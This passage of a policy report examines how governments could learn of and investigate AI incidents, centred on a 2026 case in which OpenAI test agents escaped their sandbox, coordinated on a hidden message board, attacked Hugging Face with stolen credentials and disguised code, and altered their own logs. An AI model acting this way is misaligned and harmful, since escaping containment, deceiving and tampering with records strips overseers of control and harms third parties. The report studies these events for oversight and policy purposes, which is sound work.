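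Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" death, serious disruption and other harms. That definition includes near misses, but to apply it, staff have to estimate the consequences. If a model is about to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant, the people on call may know too little about water systems to judge what could follow. Comparing the event with a written claim should be quicker, because the developer has already done much of the thinking.

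Other dangerous industries already have similar deadlines. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on the severity of the event. In 2024 one plant reported that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

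The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Ortega acknowledges. A developer could reduce its duties by making fewer claims, so an agency might have to review each case and insist that it include some broad claims. Ortega does not say how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use.

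That extension would be essential for an incident like July's. The next table applies each trigger to three events from the July incident, assuming OpenAI would have claimed in a safety case that its test environment kept agents off the internet and away from other systems.

| Trigger | 26 May: agents reach the internet | 5 July: internal system found compromised | 11–13 July: Hugging Face attacked |
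|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage | No | No | No |
| Deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Threat to another organisation's confidential data, as OpenAI proposes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Weakened safety claim, extended to internal tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule triggered by a weakened safety claim is the only one that would clearly have required the developer to notify the government before the attack. It would also produce the most reports, since AI agents get around restrictions far more often than they break into another company's systems.

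### Near misses and voluntary disclosure

The British government has started to consider reporting rules. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published on 12 October 2026, ministers said they would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. They intend to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, and to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to implement them.

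The reporting duty so far has no definition, deadline or named recipient. The announcement says the bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If only the operators of those services had to report, the duty would not cover a near miss during a developer's own testing, where the 2026 incidents began.

The Frontier Model Forum would prefer that companies share most near misses voluntarily. It argues that a broad legal trigger for reporting could cause serious cases to get lost among minor ones and discourage companies from passing on early signs. Nuclear regulators' experience suggests that compulsory reporting of precursors can work, although their list of what counts is much clearer and includes unambiguous events such as the activation of a reactor protection system.

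In the meantime, OpenAI has set its own targets for publishing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure, announced on 16 September, under which any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. Safety and alignment teams review each case and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees whose concerns are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

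The procedure could reveal small incidents that no law covers. In one of the six cases published that day, a model searched public code for exposed access keys and invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so the new targets would be a large improvement.

The targets would help much less in an emergency. The slowest track is generally for complex cases involving other organisations, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it has not promised to, and legal or security concerns can delay the details. The targets also concern publication, and a minister might need to know about an attack well before it is safe to describe it in public.

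### Hotlines, interviews and whistleblowers

Officials can also receive warnings without a formal report from the developer. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal for confidential reports from both the public and developers, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim such as Hugging Face could use it, but may not know which company's model was responsible.

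Ortega suggests 24-hour telephone lines, like those US nuclear and aviation authorities run. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, add that the people answering should be able to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommend that a government agency regularly interview employees at frontier developers. In one of their fictional scenarios, employees worry about a dangerous new system but do not know whom to contact or when officials would take them seriously.

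Interviews might have helped in 2026, because an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack. An official who asked staff what had surprised them that month could have heard about it even if nobody had classified it as an "incident". However, quarterly interviews might have come too late, and interviews only work if employees feel free to answer.

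The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 bar retaliation against employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and let them use a state hotline. But they cover only staff whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Those staff must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who had only seen agents leaving each other strange messages would have struggled to meet that test.

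New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to register three named contacts for government enquiries. This could save hours when an official hears a rumour and needs to find someone at the company who can confirm it.

### Early notice and false alarms

The case against early reporting is that the first account is often wrong and that too many reports can hide the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum makes both points, and OpenAI's changing account of what happened in July supports the first. The state laws largely avoid the problem of wrong first accounts because they require only a short statement and let the developer amend it. A wrong explanation does the most damage when officials treat it as final, and they are less likely to do so if the form marks it as provisional.

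Whether notices overload the government depends on how many arrive and how long each takes to sort. Suppose a broad trigger produced 200 notices a year from all developers, of which five were serious. If an expert needed half an hour to sort each one, sorting them all would take 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. If every notice led to a day of meetings among several departments, the system would soon be overwhelmed. A broad duty to notify is therefore practical only if most notices can be short and someone qualified can close them quickly.

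Arnold and Llerena propose a similar division. Developers would send brief notices about a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures in unreleased models, and make the most demanding disclosures about a narrower set. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, could have relaxed deadlines so that engineers can concentrate on containing the damage. Relaxed deadlines seem right for the full report, but less so for the notice. The events of early July show that an attack can follow a warning within days, and writing a three-sentence notice would not have delayed the engineers much.

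Even so, a notice on 8 July might not have changed anything. It would probably have described a compromised internal server, now offline, and a flaw already reported to the vendor. OpenAI's own incident leaders had not seen the significance of agents cooperating to escape their limits, and an emergency official reading a short statement would have been even less likely to. The notice would have helped only if it reached someone who knew enough to ask what the agents had been doing on the server and whether the tests were still running.

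## Access: seeing a developer's logs, models and test results

An official who wants to know what an AI agent did on a compromised server must either see the developer's records or rely on someone who has. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine records of the July attack eight days after the company disclosed its role. The terms of that agreement limited what they, and therefore anyone relying on their report, could learn.

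### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from a reply to a letter to a copy of the model. Each level can settle different questions.

| Level of access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | What the company will state on the record | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| Queries to a model | What that version can do and how it responds to a given prompt | What other versions did during the incident |
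| Transcripts and logs | What the agents did, in what order and with what written reasoning | Whether they would do it again in other conditions |
| Staff and internal documents | Who knew what, how the safeguards should have worked, how the company chose the records it shared | Anything that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Model weights | How the model behaves after changes to its settings or training, and what happens inside it as it works | What people at the company decided |

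A developer can easily answer a reviewer's questions in writing, but the reviewer will find the answers hard to check. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on the company's replies to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also let METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. This access let METR test the company's argument more thoroughly than the public could, but the replies were still Anthropic's own account.

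OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, offensive cyber skills and the ability to work alone on long tasks. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deceptive behaviour in models, thinks this access is too narrow. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, and so could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by querying a model. Apollo was seeking the kind of inside role it recommends, but the July incident supports its main point, since one of the two models involved was an internal research model.

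More access at one level does not make up for a lack of it at another. METR and Redwood had transcripts and could interview staff, so they could describe what the agents did and quote their reasoning. But they could not query the research model, which meant they had no way to change the instructions and see whether the agents would attack again.

Few investigations need the weights themselves, because a developer can let outsiders run most experiments on its own machines.

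### Copying the data or bringing in the analysts

A developer can give outside investigators a copy of its data or let them analyse it on its premises. With a copy, investigators can use their own tools, return to the data months later and compare it with the victim's records. But the developer first has to remove whatever it cannot share, and a second organisation then has to keep the copy safe.

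Analysts who work at the developer's offices can start sooner and see more, because the developer can check their notes before anything leaves the building. The developer also controls their hours, their computers and what they take away. METR and Redwood worked this way. They ran some experiments on an early, partial set of records and could not repeat them on the full set before their time on site ended, so some findings in their report may leave out relevant events.

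### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to a deeper inquiry into the agents' "motives".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

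The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and whether the test had contributed. The first six resembled questions from METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the last. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

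The agreement excluded questions that a regulator would probably have asked first, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems and whether its planned repairs would be effective. The investigators also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request data and wait for staff to collect it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and its own researchers could not use it either. The company's safety filters interfered with the analysis, as other providers' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI supplied a version without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute.

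The investigators received much more data on later visits. The agents had communicated through an improvised message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board data | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Write a first draft, without confident conclusions |
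| 5–6 August | About 285 | All 1.2 million entries | Begin tracing messages to their authors and find that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Reconstruct the main events and confirm that little was missing |

On the second visit, the investigators found that the transcripts were incomplete. They picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could locate the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. For the third visit, it searched for any transcript that mentioned the message board, which raised coverage to a little over 90%.

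The investigators could also correct mistakes with the fuller data. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been directing hundreds of others.

On 3 August, METR offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and getting a faster report that described the gaps. OpenAI chose the faster report, saying it would need much more time to assemble all the data. It decided to supply broader data after METR stated in the second draft that most of the activity was missing. METR's freedom to describe the limits of its data therefore seems to have given OpenAI a reason to reduce them.

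The process took 28 days from agreement to publication, but the investigators spent only six of those days on site. They submitted their last major draft on 19 August, and two rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI took most of the following week.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

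Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and edited the result, and because METR would depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Fortune also drew attention to the narrow dates, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

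Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, said that AI companies often ignore the safety practices of other industries. Khlaaf thinks AI companies could let outsiders examine their systems, because outsiders can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

METR's defence is that OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked. It considers this a precedent worth protecting because another company might refuse to invite investigators if the experience went too badly. METR acknowledges that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

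The critics are right about the terms, and METR's admission strengthens their case. But METR contradicted OpenAI's public explanation of why the agents attacked, so the terms did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome finding. The report's statements are more reliable than its choice of emphasis, since outsiders cannot know how METR would have written it without worrying about future access. A government also cannot rely on this precedent, because the next developer is free to ignore it.

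### OpenSAFELY and access to patient records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in England found a way to analyse sensitive records without taking copies. In spring 2020, doctors knew that some groups were dying at higher rates, but not how much of the difference came from age, poverty or existing illness. Family doctors' records could show this, but they contain some of people's most private information.

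A team from the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built a platform called OpenSAFELY with TPP, a company that already stored the records of about 40% of England's patients. The records stayed in TPP's data centre, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Researchers now write their analysis on dummy data, publish the code and send it to run on the real records. Staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them.

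The team took about six weeks to build the platform and publish its first results, on 7 May 2020. The final version of the study, by Williamson, Walker and colleagues in *Nature*, covered more than 17 million adults and 10,926 deaths linked to COVID-19. After adjustment for age and other factors, men had a 59% higher risk of death than women. Black and South Asian people had a risk more than 40% higher than white people. Existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of that difference, so officials could not assume that protecting patients with known conditions would remove it.

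The speed depended on decisions that software engineers could not make. In March 2020 the health secretary had issued notices allowing organisations to use confidential patient information for the pandemic response, and NHS England took legal responsibility for the data. TPP also had little reason to fear the results, because nobody was investigating its conduct.

Parts of the method would work for AI incidents. An official could write a search to count how many of a developer's agents had contacted outside systems since April, and the developer could run it without releasing any transcripts. Publishing the code would let others check whether the search was too narrow, as OpenAI's first search for transcripts was.

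However, investigators would have to read individual transcripts, not just counts, to learn why the agents acted. An outsider would still need to check that the developer had searched all its records.

### Why developers take time to open their records

Legal privilege is one cause of delay. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A raw log does not become privileged just because a lawyer has read it, but an expert's analysis of the log might be privileged. This is why companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic experts.

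Settling whether the protection applies can take months. The bank Capital One announced a data breach in 2019. Ten months later, in May 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the people suing it a report by the security company Mandiant. The court found that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of litigation. Most US courts also hold that a company loses the protection against everyone else if it gives privileged material to a government agency. Lawyers may therefore advise against sharing an analysis even when the engineers want to help.

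Trade secrets cause a different kind of delay, because someone has to review the material line by line. OpenAI's redactions included figures about the length of transcripts and parts of some agents' names. It also restricted quotations from the agents' reasoning on intellectual property grounds. Competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models, but this risk is a much stronger reason to withhold material from the public than from an official with a duty of confidentiality.

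Privacy was a smaller problem in July because most of the records came from agents being tested. An incident involving a public chatbot would raise more privacy concerns, since the logs could include users' medical questions or confidential work documents. The developer would have to remove this material or find investigators with the legal authority to see it.

Security is also a reason for caution. Logs of a cyberattack can contain working exploits and valid passwords, and whoever holds them becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. Its experience supports rules on how evaluators store data,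 which evaluators could meet before an incident.

### Embedded assessors and auditors

Negotiating all this during an emergency wastes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside their companies with continuing access. The table compares these arrangements with METR and Redwood's investigation and with systems based on legal powers.

| Arrangement | Basis | Who decides what outsiders see | Who can hold back findings |
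|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Voluntary agreement | OpenAI, in response to requests | OpenAI, for any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Anthropic, which gives access similar to its own risk staff's | Anthropic, in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI and each assessor, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and request delays |
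| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge | The company and its auditor | Depends on their contract |
| European Commission | AI Act | The Commission, within its legal powers | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| US air accident investigators | Federal law | The investigators | The investigators, with special protection for cockpit recordings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses assessors instead of publishing everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The assessors see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions about the risks.

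Anthropic has given six METR staff laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners to the largest banks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove some kinds of information, including customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged material, according to Dmytro Syzov's account for the news site InternetUA (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are much better than those of the July investigation.

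OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each has a specific task. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right that had proved useful to METR in August.

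In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He thought the pilot might still satisfy the White House accord, a weaker commitment.

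In an emergency, METR's team at Anthropic could begin on the first day because it already has equipment, contacts and agreed redaction rules, and its remit includes reporting on incidents. By contrast, an assessor at OpenAI whose task is to review tests might need a new agreement before it could investigate an attack.

Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This would suit Ortega's proposed reporting rule, because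 an assessor who had already tested a claim could quickly recognise an incident that contradicted it.

Under the White House accord signed in September, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. How useful they are in an incident will depend on whether their contracts let them see records at short notice and speak to the government.

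### Powers to compel access

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access to the model through the interface that software developers use, or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

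The Commission could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026, which fell between METR's first and second visits to OpenAI. The powers might also be hard to use in a similar case, since the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market and OpenAI had not released the research model. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a different incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but according to Fortune, the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has demanded records about either incident.

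Individual members of the US Congress have no comparable power, so Casar could not compel OpenAI to hand over its logs. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, but the committee's majority usually decides whether to issue one. Pat Ryan, a Democrat who wrote to OpenAI with Casar, promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November's midterm elections. They did, which makes hearings more likely.

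Air accident investigators have the powers that critics of the July terms would like to see. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, examine equipment, copy records and issue subpoenas. It also relies on the companies involved, whose engineers know the aircraft best, and invites them to join the investigation as "parties". Their representatives may not hold legal positions or represent insurers, and the NTSB decides what to investigate and conclude.

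US law also reduces the companies' fear of cooperating. People suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's reports as evidence in court. The board cannot release cockpit voice recordings to the public, although it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. A similar rule for AI could let investigators read an agent's full reasoning while limiting what they publish. It would also weaken the argument that companies will be open only if access is voluntary.

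Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often leave for an accident site within hours. Government AI investigators with the same powers could have started on the day OpenAI disclosed its role, chosen their own questions and briefed ministers before publishing anything. They might not have produced a public account much sooner than METR and Redwood, which needed 28 days. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about 30 days after an accident and takes one to two years to finish its investigation.

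Even then, a company can be slow to comply. A panel blew off a Boeing 737 during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that worked on such panels. Boeing provided the names that day, but said it had found no record of removing the panel at its factory. Investigators of an AI incident would face the same problem if the developer had not kept its logs.

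## Vetting: judging evidence that has not been checked

A developer's logs may be wrong even if it hands over all of them. In July, OpenAI's agents altered some of the logs of their own actions. METR and Redwood learned this only on their third visit, in mid-August, more than two weeks after they began. An official relying on their first two drafts would have had no reason to suspect that the logs had been altered.

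A decision-maker needs to know whether evidence is authentic, complete and correctly interpreted, whether the finding holds in other conditions, and whether its source stands to gain from it. Scientists leave much of this to peer review, which is too slow for the first days of an incident.

### Five questions

Each question has a rough check that takes hours and a thorough one that takes weeks.

| Question | Check that takes hours | Check that takes weeks |
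|---|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? | Compare a few entries with the victim's or cloud host's own logs | Examine the logging system for tampering and reconcile all the logs |
| Is it complete? | Pick known events at random and look for each in the record | Search all the developer's systems and explain every gap |
| Is it read correctly? | Have two people read the same extracts separately | Have a second team repeat the whole analysis |
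| Does the finding hold elsewhere? | Look for earlier tests of the same or similar models | Rerun the event and test other models |
| Does the source gain from it? | Ask who paid, who chose the data and who could edit the result | Compare the source's past claims with what later proved true |

The quick checks are better at exposing bad evidence than at confirming good evidence. For example, investigators often compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the investigators copied it, but the entries may already have been false when they did.

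Evidence can also be unredacted but incomplete. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but the first sets of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

### Altered records

METR estimated that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the 1,300 or so transcripts. All the alterations it found were small tests and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

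This matters more for some findings than for others. The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack draws on many transcripts and on the agents' messages, so it would still be supported without any one of those records. A claim about what a single agent did at a particular moment might depend on just one record.

The copy of the agents' message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July, raised a similar doubt. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to the system that held the board and could have changed or deleted messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the copy. If OpenAI had copied the board when its responders first found the system compromised, and then at regular intervals, investigators could have compared the versions.

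The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, which investigators needed to put events in order. METR estimated these from clues such as moments when an agent had checked a clock. To test the method, it hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the trials came disproportionately from stretches with plenty of clues, so METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Its estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. A government could ask any developer for a similarly small sample of times.

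### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its check of 100 random messages on the final set of transcripts. For each message, an AI analyst searched for the action that produced it.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Overall coverage was only a little over 90% because many of these agents' transcripts had gaps. A separate calculation suggested that technical resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with that figure.

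If investigators can trace 93 messages in a sample of 100, the share they could trace in the full set is probably between 86% and 97%. That is easily precise enough to tell this set from the earlier one, but not to tell 90% from 95%. Halving the width of that range would take a sample of about 400 messages.

The sample also came from a single message board, so it could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. And a search can miss things that are there. The investigators had searched for the agents that wrote 15 messages and found three. When OpenAI repeated the search more carefully, it found six, which showed that the investigators had overstated a real gap.

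The method works best when the developer has not chosen the list of events. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events would have been ideal. An official could have picked 100 of them at random and asked OpenAI to find the matching entry for each.

### AI-assisted analysis

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

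These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators missed some of these errors for a while, and they expect others remain. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Both analysts ran on the same model, so the second was a poor check on the first.

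GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. One automated search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. A minister who hears either number needs to know what the search counted.

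METR still thinks AI was essential, because a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without it. But people have to check what the AI produces, which adds a new delay. METR ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts and did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

Investigators can prepare for this by measuring how often their AI analysts are wrong. They could give the analysts transcripts that people have already read closely and count the mistakes. AISI has published a statistical method for assessing AI graders. It has also published an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript.

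### Who gains from a finding

Developers benefit when their models look powerful and when they look safe. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in cybersecurity, with a score of 100% on a test called ExploitBench. OpenAI also reported that in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims may well be true, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish each.

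Outside experts have interests too. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to the US government, tested AI models as attackers in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The company concluded that the United States must speed up its work on AI for both attack and defence, which would probably bring the company business. AISI, like METR, relies on developers' cooperation.

This helps officials decide which claims to check first, but it is not a reason to dismiss the evidence. A statement that harms its source's interests usually deserves more trust, as when METR contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack.

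### When a second report adds little

Agreement between two reports is weaker evidence if the same mistake could have affected both, though decision-makers often find any agreement reassuring.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a developer's agents are still active in a hospital network. They commission a report of a kind that confirms such a claim 90% of the time when it is true, and wrongly confirms it 10% of the time when it is false. If the report confirms the claim, the probability that it is true is:

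(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 69%

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such claims, of which 200 are true and 800 false.

| | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Confirmed by one report | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Confirmed by a second, independent report | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Confirmed by a second report from the same logs | 178 | 76 | 70% |

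A second team working independently wrongly confirms only a tenth of the 80 false claims that the first team confirmed. But if misleading logs caused the first team's errors, a second team reading the same logs will probably repeat them. If the second team confirms 99% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones that the first team confirmed, as in the last row, its report raises the probability that a claim is true by only about one percentage point.

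If a second, independent report instead contradicts the first, the probability falls back to 20%, leaving officials no more certain than they were before either report.

The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August are closer to the last row than to the one above it. Both relied on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. Hugging Face's logs came from another company's machines, so agreement between those logs and OpenAI's is much stronger evidence. Before counting how many reports agree, officials should ask where the data in each one came from.

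### How governments re-test a developer's claims

Governments can get independent evidence by testing a model themselves. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people disagreed about how large an advance it was. AISI had early access to the model. It had also run the same cyber tests since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could compare the model fairly with earlier ones.

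AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. It had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

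Mythos Preview failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

By December, AISI had built a much harder simulation with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the new network had stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network's design had been through a security review.

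| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Larger security effort, with no planted way in |
| Completed attacks | 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Known fault | None stated | A set-up error that gave a head start |

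GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run does not count because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and twelve out of twelve with a rate as low as 74%. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

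The set-up error is harder to assess. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the error, the disabled safeguards and the absence of a security team as reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company. If the error gave all three models the same advantage, it cannot explain why two succeeded and one failed, but it could still have made the network easier to break into than AISI intended. The obvious check is to correct the error and run the test again.

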